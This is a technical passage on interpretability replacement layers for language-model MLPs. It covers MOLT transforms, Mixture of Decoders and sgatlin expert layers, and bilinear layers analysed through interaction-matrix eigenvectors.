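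Lindsey and colleagues also mention a tanh penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only slightly larger for a strongly active transform than for a moderately active one, so it roughly counts the active transforms.

The gate function $\phi$ could be a switch that outputs 0 or 1, or it could be graded, like a ReLU, with an output that is zero below the threshold and grows with the input above it. The Frobenius factor suggests a graded gate, because a switch always outputs 1 when it is on, so training can't shrink the gate's output and enlarge the matrix to compensate. A switch is also harder to train, because its slope is zero on both sides of the threshold and gradient descent needs a substitute gradient. The two forms recover different nonlinearities.

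### Switching a matrix and multiplying by a number

When a switch turns each transform on or off, the layer is linear as long as the same transforms stay on, as a transcoder is linear as long as the same features stay active. The layer can apply a whole matrix in one context and omit it in others, and the switching decision doesn't alter the values that the matrix passes on.

With a graded gate, an active transform outputs $(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,M_t x$, which is quadratic in the input because it multiplies one linear function of $x$ by others. For a plain context, the gate's magnitude adds unwanted variation to the output. If the threshold is 0.5 and the direction that marks the context has value 1.1 instead of 1, the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the output grows by 20%. This is a milder error than the transcoder's, where the same change shifts every coefficient by a constant and so alters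 the direction of the output as well as its length.

The magnitude is useful for arithmetic. Suppose the model spaces the ten final digits evenly around a circle, with digit $a$ at angle $36a$ degrees, and keeps the two operands on separate circles in the residual stream. Adding 9 then means rotating by $9\times 36=324$ degrees. This rotation takes the digit 6 from 216 degrees to 540, which is equivalent to 180, the angle of the digit 5.

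A switch can exploit this with ten transforms. The gate of each one detects one final digit of the second operand, and its matrix rotates the first operand's circle by the matching angle. A graded gate needs only four. Rotation by an angle $\beta$ equals

$$R(\beta) = \cos\beta\; I + \sin\beta\; Q,$$

where $I$ leaves the circle alone and $Q$ turns it by 90 degrees. The numbers $\cos\beta$ and $\sin\beta$ are the coordinates of the second operand, so a gate can read them directly. Each can be positive or negative, and a gate passes only one sign, which gives two transforms for the cosine (with matrices $I$ and $-I$) and two for the sine (with $Q$ and $-Q$). The table compares these layers with the lookup table for a residual stream of width $d$, ignoring thresholds.

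| Replacement | Units | Active per sum | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder with one feature per pair of digits | 100 | 1 | $200d$ |
| Transforms with switches | 10 | 1 | $50d$ |
| Transforms with graded gates | 4 | 1 or 2 | $20d$ |

The smallest version, with four graded transforms, is harder to interpret than a layer with one rotation per digit. One of its gates opens when the second operand ends in 0, 1, 2, 8 or 9, an odd condition to see in a list of examples, while each gate in the ten-rotation layer opens for a single digit. Training also wouldn't necessarily find the smallest version. Its L1 penalty, averaged over the ten digits, is about 26% higher than the ten-rotation layer's, so a MOLT with parameters to spare would tend towards ten narrow transforms. The ten-rotation layer is still a table, but it needs only one entry per digit instead of one per pair of digits.

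### The Jacobian of a transform

A transform with a graded gate depends on the input through both its gate and its matrix, so its Jacobian has two terms:

$$J_t(x) = \phi_t\,M_t + \phi_t'\,(M_t x)\,e_t^{\top}.$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the gate's value and $\phi_t'$ its slope, which is 1 for an open ReLU-like gate. In the first term, a small change in the input passes through the matrix and is scaled by the gate. In the second, a change along $e_t$ opens the gate further, which scales up the transform's existing output. The Jacobian of a gated MLP has the same two parts, one for each projection of its neurons. If the gate is a switch, the second term disappears.

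The second term has rank 1, but it doesn't raise the rank of the total. The vector $M_t x$ is a combination of the columns of $U_t$, so

$$J_t(x) = U_t\big[\phi_t V_t + \phi_t'\,(V_t x)\,e_t^{\top}\big],$$

which has rank at most $r_t$. The Jacobian of the whole layer can therefore have a rank as high as the sum of the ranks of the active transforms, up to the width of the stream. With five active transforms of rank 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32, the limit is 992, while a transcoder with five active features can't exceed 5. This is the reason that Lindsey and colleagues give for their finding that a MOLT's Jacobian matches the MLP's better than a transcoder's does at the same L0.

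The rank limit may still overstate how varied a graded transform's response to small input changes is. Under the same assumption of uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the two terms are about equally large when the gate's input is one standard deviation above the threshold. Closer to the threshold, $\phi_t$ is small and the second term dominates, so the transform responds to small changes much as a single transcoder feature with write direction $M_t x$ would.

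How often this happens depends on the distribution of the gate's input. If the input is normally distributed and the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, the gate opens on about one token in 700, and on those tokens the input exceeds the threshold by only 0.28 standard deviations on average. The second term is typically several times larger than the first in this case. If the gate detects a distinct context, such as text in Spanish, its input should exceed the threshold by far more, and the matrix would account for most of the response.

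### Why transforms need features on both sides

A transcoder feature is both a unit of computation and a unit of representation. Its write direction is a fixed vector, so a researcher can look up which output words it favours or which later features read it. A transform has no fixed write direction, because the direction it writes in depends on the input. Lindsey and colleagues describe transforms as "purely computational objects" that connect the representation before the layer to the one after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also separates MOLTs from transcoders, classing MOLTs as a change to a network's computational primitives. It groups them with methods that make models interpretable by design, although a MOLT, like a transcoder, imitates an already trained layer.

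To say what a transform does, a researcher needs features for its inputs and for its outputs. Lindsey and colleagues get them by training one SAE on the residual stream before the layer and another on the stream after it. If the first SAE writes the input as a sum of directions $d_s$ with activations $a_s$, then the contribution of input feature $s$, through transform $t$, to a later feature with read direction $q$ is

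$$\phi_t\;a_s\;\,q^{\top}U_tV_t\,d_s.$$

The factor $q^{\top}U_tV_t\,d_s$ depends only on the weights. It measures how strongly the transform would turn one feature into the other, while $\phi_t$ and $a_s$ determine how much of that effect occurs on the current token. Lindsey and colleagues compare a transform to an attention head, which also combines a token-dependent part (where the head attends) with a fixed matrix that converts what it reads into what it writes. In an attribution graph, they attach transforms to the edges between SAE features.

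Pairing a MOLT with SAEs adds a second source of error. A transcoder learns its features and its imitation of the layer in the same training run, whereas here the SAEs add their own reconstruction errors to the MOLT's. The pairing also multiplies the number of terms to interpret: with 20 active transforms and 50 active input features at a token, the layer's output splits into 1,000 terms, plus whatever the first SAE missed.

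Lindsey and colleagues suggest a possible use for these products that they had not yet explored. An SAE of limited size has no feature for a rare concept, so the concept ends up in the SAE's error. But if the concept arises when a fairly common transform acts on a fairly common feature, that pair identifies it. One could then rewrite part of the SAE's error after the layer as a sum over pairs of transforms and features from before the layer.

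### How many transforms, and of what rank

A set of independent full-rank matrices would need too many parameters. Oldfield and colleagues, who developed a very similar layer at the same time in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), keep full rank and share parameters between the matrices. Lindsey and colleagues keep the matrices separate and limit their rank. Their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a mixture of transforms with ranks 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32. There are $N$ transforms of rank 512, and the number doubles each time the rank halves, which gives $16N$ of rank 32. The total rank at each size is $512N$, so each size gets an equal share of the matrix parameters. They make a larger MOLT by raising $N$.

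For $N=1$ this gives 31 transforms with a total rank of 2,560. In a stream of width $d$, a transform of rank $r$ has $2rd$ parameters in its two factors and $d+1$ in its gate, while a transcoder feature has $2d+1$. Together, the 31 transforms have $5{,}151d+31$ parameters, about as many as 2,576 transcoder features. At Gemma 3 4B's width that is 13.2 million, so a MOLT with $N=6$, or 186 transforms, would be about the size of the MLP layer it replaces. A MOLT with as many parameters as the public transcoder with 262,000 features would have about 3,200 transforms.

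The experiments on Haiku's middle layer used bigger models than that. Lindsey and colleagues matched each MOLT to a transcoder with the same number of parameters. The largest transcoder had about 10 million features, which matches a MOLT with about 120,000 transforms. At that scale a MOLT no longer has fewer parameters than the layer it explains. MOLTs are claimed to be efficient because they reach a given error with far fewer parameters than transcoders do.

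Mixing ranks worked better than using a single rank at equal parameter count, though Lindsey and colleagues say they haven't searched the possibilities thoroughly. They compared the options by squared error at a given L0, which favours large matrices because L0 counts a transform as one unit whether its rank is 32 or 512. Only the fixed parameter count counteracts this. The mixture that scores best may therefore not have the transforms that are simplest to explain.

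A MOLT has about 83 times fewer gates than a transcoder with the same number of parameters, so it can distinguish far fewer conditions. It suits a layer that applies a few hundred broad operations but is a poor fit for one that stores many small, unrelated facts. To write a fixed vector when a particular phrase appears, a transcoder needs only one feature, which stores $2d$ numbers. The smallest transform in this allocation stores about $65d$, and it can write a fixed vector only if part of the input stays constant, because its output otherwise scales with what its matrix reads.

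Transcoders do seem good at such narrow jobs. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested features for 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best feature for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase. The best transcoder feature did in 75.6% of cases, while the best of the model's own neurons almost never did. They didn't test MOLTs. It is also unclear whether the model itself has a separate unit for each phrase. If it doesn't, a MOLT loses little by lacking one.

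## Layers built from many linear experts

A MOLT with as many parameters as the public Gemma transcoder would have only about 3,200 transforms. Other researchers have built layers from tens of thousands of linear experts, each a matrix that a gate switches on for some tokens. Some of these layers imitate a trained MLP layer, and others replace the MLP layer before training starts. Ordinary ReLU networks are already exactly equivalent to mixtures of linear experts.

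### The experts inside a ReLU layer

Consider an MLP layer with $m$ ReLU neurons and no biases, in which neuron $i$ reads the direction $r_i$ and writes the direction $o_i$. Each input switches on some set $S$ of neurons. The inputs that switch on the same set form an activation region, and everywhere in that region the layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \Big(\sum_{i\in S} o_i\,r_i^{\top}\Big)\,x,$$

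which is a fixed matrix times the input. Crossing into a neighbouring region usually turns one neuron on or off and so adds or removes one rank-1 term.

Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks of any depth. Their network has $L-1$ hidden layers of $m$ units and a single output. A path $\pi$ picks one unit from each hidden layer, so there are $m^{L-1}$ paths. The theorem states that the output is

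$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{\pi} f_\pi(x)\,g_\pi(x).$$

The gate $f_\pi(x)$ is 1 if every unit on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. The expert $g_\pi(x)$ is linear in $x$. It is the dot product of $x$ with the weights of the path's first unit, multiplied by all the later weights along the path.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0. Each hidden layer therefore applies its weight matrix and then a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. Multiplying out these matrices gives one term per path, and a term is nonzero only if all the units on its path are on.

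An MLP layer has one hidden layer, so each path passes through a single neuron. The theorem's experts are then the original neurons, written as rank-1 matrices $o_i r_i^{\top}$, and many of them are active at once. Having only one expert active at a time requires a separate expert for each activation region.

### Too many regions to read

A ReLU layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ neurons has at most $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$ linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) traces this formula to work from 2013. For a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, this bound is about $10^{748}$. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) calls exact enumeration prohibitive and estimates the count by sampling.

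Real inputs might fall into only a few of the possible regions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) checked this in a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained on sequences of brackets. Each MLP layer has only 64 inputs and 256 neurons. In a sample of 220,738 inputs, the first layer had 67,313 distinct activation patterns and the second had 145,834. With one linear expert per pattern, the second layer would need about two experts for every three inputs in the sample.

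Merging regions that share a linear map doesn't shorten the list much. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that most regions generically have different maps. As Yadav and colleagues note, earlier theory shows that a randomly initialised network has only polynomially many regions, and experiments suggest that training doesn't change the number drastically. For a single layer, though, the formula above is already polynomial in the number of neurons, and its degree is the number of inputs, so with 768 inputs the number of regions can still be enormous.

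The number of regions overstates how varied a layer's behaviour is, because neighbouring regions differ only in whether one neuron is active. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposed using these regions, or polytopes, as the basic units of description. It argued that regions can have a single meaning where directions have several, and that the density of region boundaries reflects boundaries in meaning. On this view, a useful expert would cover a large group of similar regions.

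Smooth activation functions don't produce linear regions, but freezing every nonlinear factor at its value for one input gives a matrix that reproduces the output for that input almost exactly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for entire transformers. The matrix doesn't hold for nearby inputs, so each input needs its own.

### Approximations with fewer pieces

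Several papers from 2026 give up exactness and use far fewer pieces. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) uses two, a fixed matrix and the full MLP layer, with a small gate that chooses between them for each token. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, this degrades performance by less than 1% relative to the unmodified model in each of layers 7 to 15. Using the matrix for every token degrades performance by less than 4% in those layers, but by 513% in the first layer. The gate identifies which tokens need the nonlinearity, but the method doesn't explain what happens to them, because they still go through the original MLP.

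A single matrix can be enough in some layers. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) computes the best linear approximation to each MLP layer without training. In GPT-2, this approximation explains 99.6% of the variance in block 2 but only 22% in block 8, and the other models are equally uneven across layers. The paper also warns that gradient descent can make a linear map look worse than it is. A plain linear layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge on these activations, while a factorised polynomial layer needed about 3,000. An experiment that stops training early could therefore overstate the advantage of richer units over a linear map.

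*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into up to 32,000 regions and fits ten local directions to each, using activations from Gemma and Llama models. These regions tend to group tokens by type in Gemma and by meaning in Llama. The method describes only where activations lie, so it could suggest when to switch experts but provides no matrices for computing the MLP's output.

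### Mixture of Decoders

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* introduces the Mixture of Decoders, or MxD, which imitates a trained MLP layer with tens of thousands of experts. Leaving out biases, it computes

$$z = \phi(Ex), \qquad a = \text{TopK}(Gx), \qquad \text{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n\,W_n\,z.$$

The vector $z$ holds the hidden units, as many as the original MLP has neurons, and $\phi$ is the original activation function. These units are dense, meaning nothing forces most of them to be zero. The vector $a$ holds the gates, of which only $K$ (typically 32) are open at each token. Each expert is a matrix $W_n$ that maps the hidden units to an output.

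Separate matrices would be far too large. The GPT-2 version has 21,490 experts, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs, so the experts would need $21{,}490\times 3{,}072\times 768 \approx 5.07\times10^{10}$ weights, about 400 times as many as the whole model. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build every expert from one shared decoder $D$:

$$W_n = \text{diag}(c_n)\,D.$$

The vector $c_n$ has one entry per output coordinate, and expert $n$ multiplies each row of $D$ by the corresponding entry. Together, the experts then have only $768\times(21{,}490+3{,}072)\approx 18.9$ million weights.

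| Part of the GPT-2 layer | Separate matrices | Shared decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder $E$ | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Gate $G$ | 16.5 million | 16.5 million |
| Experts | 50,701 million | 18.9 million |
| Total | 50.7 billion | 37.7 million |

Each additional expert adds 768 parameters for its gate and 768 for $c_n$, the same as a transcoder feature. A transcoder with the same total number of parameters has 24,576 features. The MxD has about 3,000 fewer experts because its hidden units use the remaining parameters.

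If no entry of $c_n$ is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, because the diagonal matrix built from $c_n$ is then invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. In the trained layers, the experts that Oldfield and colleagues measured had an average rank of 99% of the maximum for all four models. The measurement agrees with this result, but it is weak evidence about how the experts behave, since a matrix can have full rank even when a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest.

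The layer never has to construct the experts. Output coordinate $j$ of the sum is $\sum_n a_n c_{nj}\,(Dz)_j$, and $(Dz)_j$ is the same for every expert, so

$$\text{MxD}(x) = (Ca)\odot(Dz),$$

where $C$ has the vectors $c_n$ as its columns. The layer computes one dense output, $Dz$, and rescales each coordinate by a number that depends on the open gates.

For models with gated MLPs, only the hidden units change:

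$$\text{MxD}_{\text{GLU}}(x) = (Ca)\odot D\big(\psi(E_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(Ex)\big).$$

Here $\psi$ is the smooth gate function of the original layer. When that gate is fully open, the output is a product of three linear functions of the input (the expert's gate and the neuron's two projections), whereas the original layer multiplies only two.

### What a shared decoder rules out

MxD experts have high rank, but they are not independent. An unrestricted matrix from 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs has 2.4 million free entries, while each MxD expert has 768 of its own. For a given output coordinate, every expert uses the same combination of hidden units and can change only the scale of that combination.

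Suppose one context switches on the rank-512 matrix $A$ and another an unrelated matrix $B$. A MOLT needs two transforms, one for each matrix. An MxD can represent $A$ with one expert, because $\phi(c)-\phi(-c)=c$ for both ReLU and GELU, the smooth activation in GPT-2, so pairs of hidden units can compute a linear function exactly. But a second expert can only rescale the rows of $A$, so it can't produce $B$ unless every row of $B$ is a multiple of the corresponding row of $A$. The layer can still produce both matrices if its hidden units do the switching, but then the experts' gates no longer explain the switch.

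This restriction depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, because rescaling coordinates is a different operation in a different basis. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia 70M and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. If the coordinates are that arbitrary, there is no obvious reason for the model's operations to align with them. The coordinates do have some structure in GPT-2, where *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* found one output coordinate with about 100 times the median variance.

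Oldfield and colleagues also consider rescaling the hidden units instead, so that $W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n)$. Each expert would then select which hidden units matter in its context, which might be easier to interpret. But each $c_n$ would have 3,072 entries instead of 768, so the same number of parameters in these vectors would allow about a quarter as many experts.

### The nonlinearity that remains inside

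MxD experts are linear in the hidden units $z$, and these are themselves nonlinear functions of the input. With its gates fixed, a MOLT is a single matrix applied to the input. An MxD with its gates fixed is

$$\text{diag}(s)\,D\,\phi(Ex), \qquad s = Ca,$$

which is an ordinary dense MLP with as many neurons as the one it imitates. The gates pick a context, but the computation within that context still passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons.

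Oldfield and colleagues tested how much MxDs rely on the activation function in their hidden units by training them with different ones. In models that use GELU, replacing it with ReLU up to doubled the normalised error. For Llama 3.2 3B, matching the model's gated activation reduced the error by almost a factor of ten compared with ungated hidden units. The choice of activation function should matter much less if most of the layer's nonlinearity came from the experts.

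In the extreme case, a single expert could reproduce the MLP layer exactly. This happens if its gate equals 1 at every token, which a bias in the gate would allow, all entries of its $c_n$ are 1, and $E$ and $D$ copy the original weights. The error would be zero with one useful expert, but we would learn nothing about the layer.

Training starts far from this solution, with $D$ set to zero, but moves partway towards it. Oldfield and colleagues found that MxDs by default learn a shared expert that is active for every token and performs a common base transformation, while the other $K-1$ experts specialise. They compare it to the skip path of a skip transcoder, but this understates the shared expert's complexity, because a skip path is one linear map and the shared expert contains a whole dense MLP. Varying $K$ at random during training largely removes the shared expert with little increase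 in error, though all the remaining experts still use the same hidden units.

This makes the large accuracy gains of MxDs over transcoders harder to interpret. A transcoder with 32 active features computes its output from 32 numbers, while an MxD with 32 active experts uses 32 gates and, in GPT-2, another 3,072 hidden units.

### Experts with no nonlinearity of their own

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, makes the opposite choice and removes the nonlinearity from the experts altogether. The layer, sgatlin (for sparsely gated linear neurons), doesn't imitate an existing MLP. It is part of a language model from the start of training, so there is no reconstruction error. Each expert is a single neuron:

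$$\text{sgatlin}(x) = \sum_{i:\,g_i\neq 0} g_i\;w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x).$$

This is a rank-1 transform with its own gate. The neurons are divided into 16 groups, and the gating network selects eight from each, so 128 are active per token.

The gating network compresses the input to 128 numbers, then computes two short lists of scores for each group. Each neuron in the group corresponds to a pair of scores, one from each list. Under Schug's scaling rule, a model with about 4 billion parameters has 10,000 neurons per group, so each group needs only 200 scores. Each layer in that model has 160,000 neurons and activates fewer than one in a thousand.

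Schug compared sgatlin with dense layers and other mixtures of experts at four training budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, giving each type of layer the same computation. The comparison used perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, where lower is better. Schug claims improved perplexity across budgets in the abstract, but only "competitive" perplexity in the results. Training times can differ even when the number of operations is the same, because current hardware runs dense computation more efficiently.

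Schug's ablation at the largest budget gives more direct evidence of how much nonlinearity a layer needs. It measured the effect of adding an activation function to the neurons of a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| sgatlin | 18.19 |
| With ReLU on each neuron | 21.09 |
| With GELU on each neuron | 20.84 |
| With Swish on each neuron | 20.64 |

Every activation function made the model worse. This may be because these functions suppress negative values and so stop a neuron from writing its output vector with both positive and negative signs, though Schug doesn't test this explanation. The order of the results is consistent with it, since ReLU removes negative values completely and Swish lets the most through.

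The neurons are linear in the input only when the gates are fixed. For the selected neurons, the gate $g_i$ is also a linear function of the input, so the layer multiplies two linear functions, like a gated MLP without its smooth function. The top-$k$ selection turns neurons on or off, and this selection and the multiplication together seem to be enough for language modelling at this scale.

The largest difference between sgatlin and an MxD is rank. Each token passes through at most 128 rank-1 matrices, so the layer has the same rank limit as a transcoder with 128 active features. It couldn't reproduce a matrix of rank 512, but a model trained with this limit never has to learn one. The result therefore suggests that a capable model can do without high-rank MLP layers, but it doesn't show that existing models, which replacement layers are meant to explain, do without them.

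Schug also tried to interpret a four-layer sgatlin model trained on simple children's stories. The gates at a token fully determine which matrix the layer applies, so Schug compared tokens by the cosine distance between their gates. Gates for characters' names clustered near those for pronouns, and the nearest matches for "dog" included other animals. To test whether the gates affect predictions, Schug took prompts such as "The turtle was" and swapped in the gates from a prompt about a different noun. This moderately shifted the model's choice of adjective towards the one that goes with the other noun. The effect was stronger at the noun than at the last word of the prompt.

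### ReLU inside each expert

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also build the layer into the model, but they keep the experts' nonlinearity. Their MoE-X has eight experts, each a small MLP, and uses two at a time. They rewrite this as one very wide MLP whose hidden layer contains the hidden units of all the experts. Each unit is scaled by its expert's gate, so the units of unused experts are zero.

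Yang and colleagues get more zeros by using ReLU in each expert and routing each token to the experts they predict will have the fewest active units. They estimate this number from the mean and variance of each expert's weights, which avoids running all eight experts. On chess transcripts, replacing GELU with ReLU cut the average number of nonzero units from about 4,091 to 166, but part of that drop occurs because GELU almost never outputs exact zeros.

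MoE-X scored 0.840 on a measure of how well its hidden units recover the state of the chessboard, against 0.608 for a dense GPT-2-style model with the same number of active parameters. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 0.734. Using ReLU alone raised that to 0.829, which accounts for most of MoE-X's gain, but in a dense model ReLU scored slightly lower than GELU.

This doesn't contradict Schug's ablation. An expert in MoE-X has 2,048 neurons behind one gate, so it needs a further threshold to select which of them contribute, whereas each neuron in sgatlin already has its own gate. Also, one study measured perplexity and the other measured agreement with a chessboard.

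PEER, an earlier layer with single-neuron experts, uses the same pairing scheme for its gates as sgatlin. It scored only 0.426 on the chessboard test, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the pairing makes the experts' gates depend on each other. Schug found a sign of this dependence in sgatlin, where neurons that share an entry in one of the two lists tend to fire together.

Gates also don't control where experts write. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) points out that two experts can specialise in different concepts and still write to the same parts of the residual stream. To prevent this, it gives each expert its own output coordinates. On a small task with known causes, this confined each cause's effect to particular coordinates, while routing alone left the effects spread out. In an MxD the overlap is nearly total, because every expert rescales the same 768 coordinates.

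## Bilinear replacement layers

A neuron in Schug's sgatlin layer multiplies two linear functions of the input. A bilinear layer uses the same products but omits the step that selects which neurons take part. It is a gated MLP without the smooth function $\sigma$:

$$B(x) = P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big).$$

Each output of a bilinear layer is a degree-two polynomial in the input. Researchers can compute the polynomial's coefficients from the layer's weights and analyse them with linear algebra, without running text through the model.

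### From three matrices to one tensor

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, set out this argument. Neuron $h$ computes $(w_h\cdot x)(v_h\cdot x)$, where $w_h$ and $v_h$ are rows of $W$ and $V$. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, so output coordinate $a$ is

$$B(x)_a = \sum_{i,j} b_{aij}\,x_i x_j, \qquad b_{aij} = \sum_h P_{ah}W_{hi}V_{hj}.$$

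The numbers $b_{aij}$ form a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. At the size of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers, this tensor would have about 16.8 billion entries. The three matrices that define it have only 79 million, so in practice one computes just the parts of the tensor needed for a given analysis.

Sharkey compares this with a ReLU layer by writing both as $m(x)\odot(Wx)$, where the vector $m(x)$ modifies the result of a linear map. In a ReLU layer $m(x)$ consists of ones and zeros, and the only general way to find them is to run the layer and see which neurons are on. In a bilinear layer $m(x)$ is itself a linear function of the input. If the input is a sum of feature directions $d_s$ with activations $a_s$, the output therefore splits into pairs:

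$$B(x) = \sum_{s,t} a_s a_t\;P\big((Wd_s)\odot(Vd_t)\big).$$

The vector for each pair of features depends only on the weights. Fifty active features give 1,275 pairs, counting each feature's pair with itself. No term involves three features at once, whereas in a ReLU layer all fifty can jointly determine whether a neuron is on. The pairs complicate attribution, because an edge starts from two features instead of one.

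Sharkey also extends the expansion to include attention. With attention patterns fixed, the input to the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer is the token embedding plus one contribution from each attention head. A model with 12 heads has 13 such sources, and the bilinear layer's output is a sum over their 169 ordered pairs. The exact expansion becomes impractical in deeper models because each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, which could reach 262,144 after 18 layers. The tensor is therefore mainly useful for studying one layer at a time.

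### Reading an interaction matrix

To study what drives the output in one direction $u$, take the dot product of $u$ with the layer's output. The result is $x^{\top}Qx$, where

$$Q = \sum_h (u\cdot p_h)\,\tfrac12\big(w_hv_h^{\top} + v_hw_h^{\top}\big)$$

and $p_h$ is column $h$ of $P$. This is the interaction matrix for $u$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the strength with which inputs $i$ and $j$ together push the output along $u$. Averaging each term with its transpose makes $Q$ symmetric, and it leaves the output unchanged because $x^{\top}Mx$ and $x^{\top}M^{\top}x$ are the same number.

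A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, so

$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

The result is a list of directions, each with a weight, and no products between different coordinates. Dropping the directions whose weights are closest to zero gives the best approximation for a given number of directions.

The product $y = x_1x_2$ is the simplest case. Its interaction matrix is

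$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ and eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Written out,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 - \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2.$$

If $x_1=3$ and $x_2=0$, each square contributes 2.25 and they cancel. If both inputs are 3, the first term is 9 and the second is 0. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore indicates that the layer multiplies two features and responds only when both are present. For a single bilinear neuron whose rows have equal length, the eigenvectors are Shabalin and Piotrowski's two effective encoders.

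The rank-512 matrix $A$ that a context switches on is also easy to read in this form. If the direction $c$ marks the context, the layer should output $(c\cdot x)\,Ax$. Along any output direction $u$, this is a single product of $c\cdot x$ and $(A^{\top}u)\cdot x$, so its interaction matrix has only two nonzero eigenvalues. If an error in the context signal makes $c\cdot x$ 1.1 instead of 1, the output only grows by 10% and keeps its direction.

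Eigenvectors are not always the features that a person would choose, however. Suppose the output is $(a\cdot x)^2+(b\cdot x)^2$ for two overlapping directions $a$ and $b$ of equal length. The eigenvectors are then $a+b$ and $a-b$, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular and $a$ and $b$ are not. Features in superposition overlap in this way. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that this may limit what we can learn from eigenvectors when an interaction matrix has high rank.

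The layer also gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, because squaring removes the sign. Adding a bias to each factor fixes this, since $(w\cdot x+b)(v\cdot x+c)$ contains linear terms as well as the product. Pearce and colleagues found no loss in performance when they left biases out of their language models, but they needed biases for a toy task that depended on a learned threshold.

### Three things called bilinear

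Research on bilinear layers covers three kinds of object, and results for one don't automatically carry over to the others.

| Object | What it learns to produce | What its weights describe |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with bilinear MLP layers | The next token | The model's own computation, exactly |
| Bilinear layer fitted to an existing MLP | The output of that MLP layer | Another layer's computation, with an error term |
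| Bilinear autoencoder | The activations it receives | A representation, with no computation from one layer to the next |

Only the fitted layer is a replacement layer. Bilinear language models are still relevant because they show whether products are enough for the task, and bilinear autoencoders are relevant because they show how sparsity changes when the units are products.

### Language models built from products

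In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer came close to the best gated layers. Sharkey notes that the comparison covered only one model size, about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues tested six-layer models of about 30 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated layer that Llama and Qwen use. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 and 1.336, because the bilinear layer takes less time to compute.

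The gap also seems small in larger models. In informal runs at about 500 million parameters, bilinear and SwiGLU models needed nearly the same amount of data to reach the same loss. Models whose attention layers were also polynomial needed about 4% more data. Polynomial attention did much worse in smaller models, possibly because the training settings suited ordinary attention. These results don't show how bilinear layers would perform at the scale of leading models.

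Pearce and colleagues also tried to convert a trained model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to bilinear layers. The Swish function in its MLP layers is $g$ times a sigmoid of $\beta g$, with $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the function is linear and the layer is bilinear. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with $\beta$ unchanged, which is about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. But fine-tuning changed the weights as well as the activation function, so a circuit in the converted model might not exist in the original.

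### What the weights revealed

To connect interaction matrices to recognisable concepts, Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers. Using an output feature's encoder direction as $u$ gives the interaction matrix for that feature. Multiplying this matrix by the write directions of two input features gives the strength of the pair's effect on the output feature.

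The main language example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature fires on negations such as "not" and "never" and favours positive words such as "good" and "safe". Another fires on negations and favours negative words, and the two write in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity $-0.975$). The strongest interactions for the first feature pair a negation feature with a feature that would otherwise favour negative words. Either feature in the pair has a negligible effect alone, so the layer computes something close to an AND.

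Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$, are clearly larger in magnitude than the rest, which is the pattern of the product $x_1x_2$. A sentiment feature without a negation activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. On tokens where the output feature is active, a value computed from these two eigenvectors alone has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to 44% of the variance, so the two directions capture the main mechanism but leave out much of the detail. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the example.

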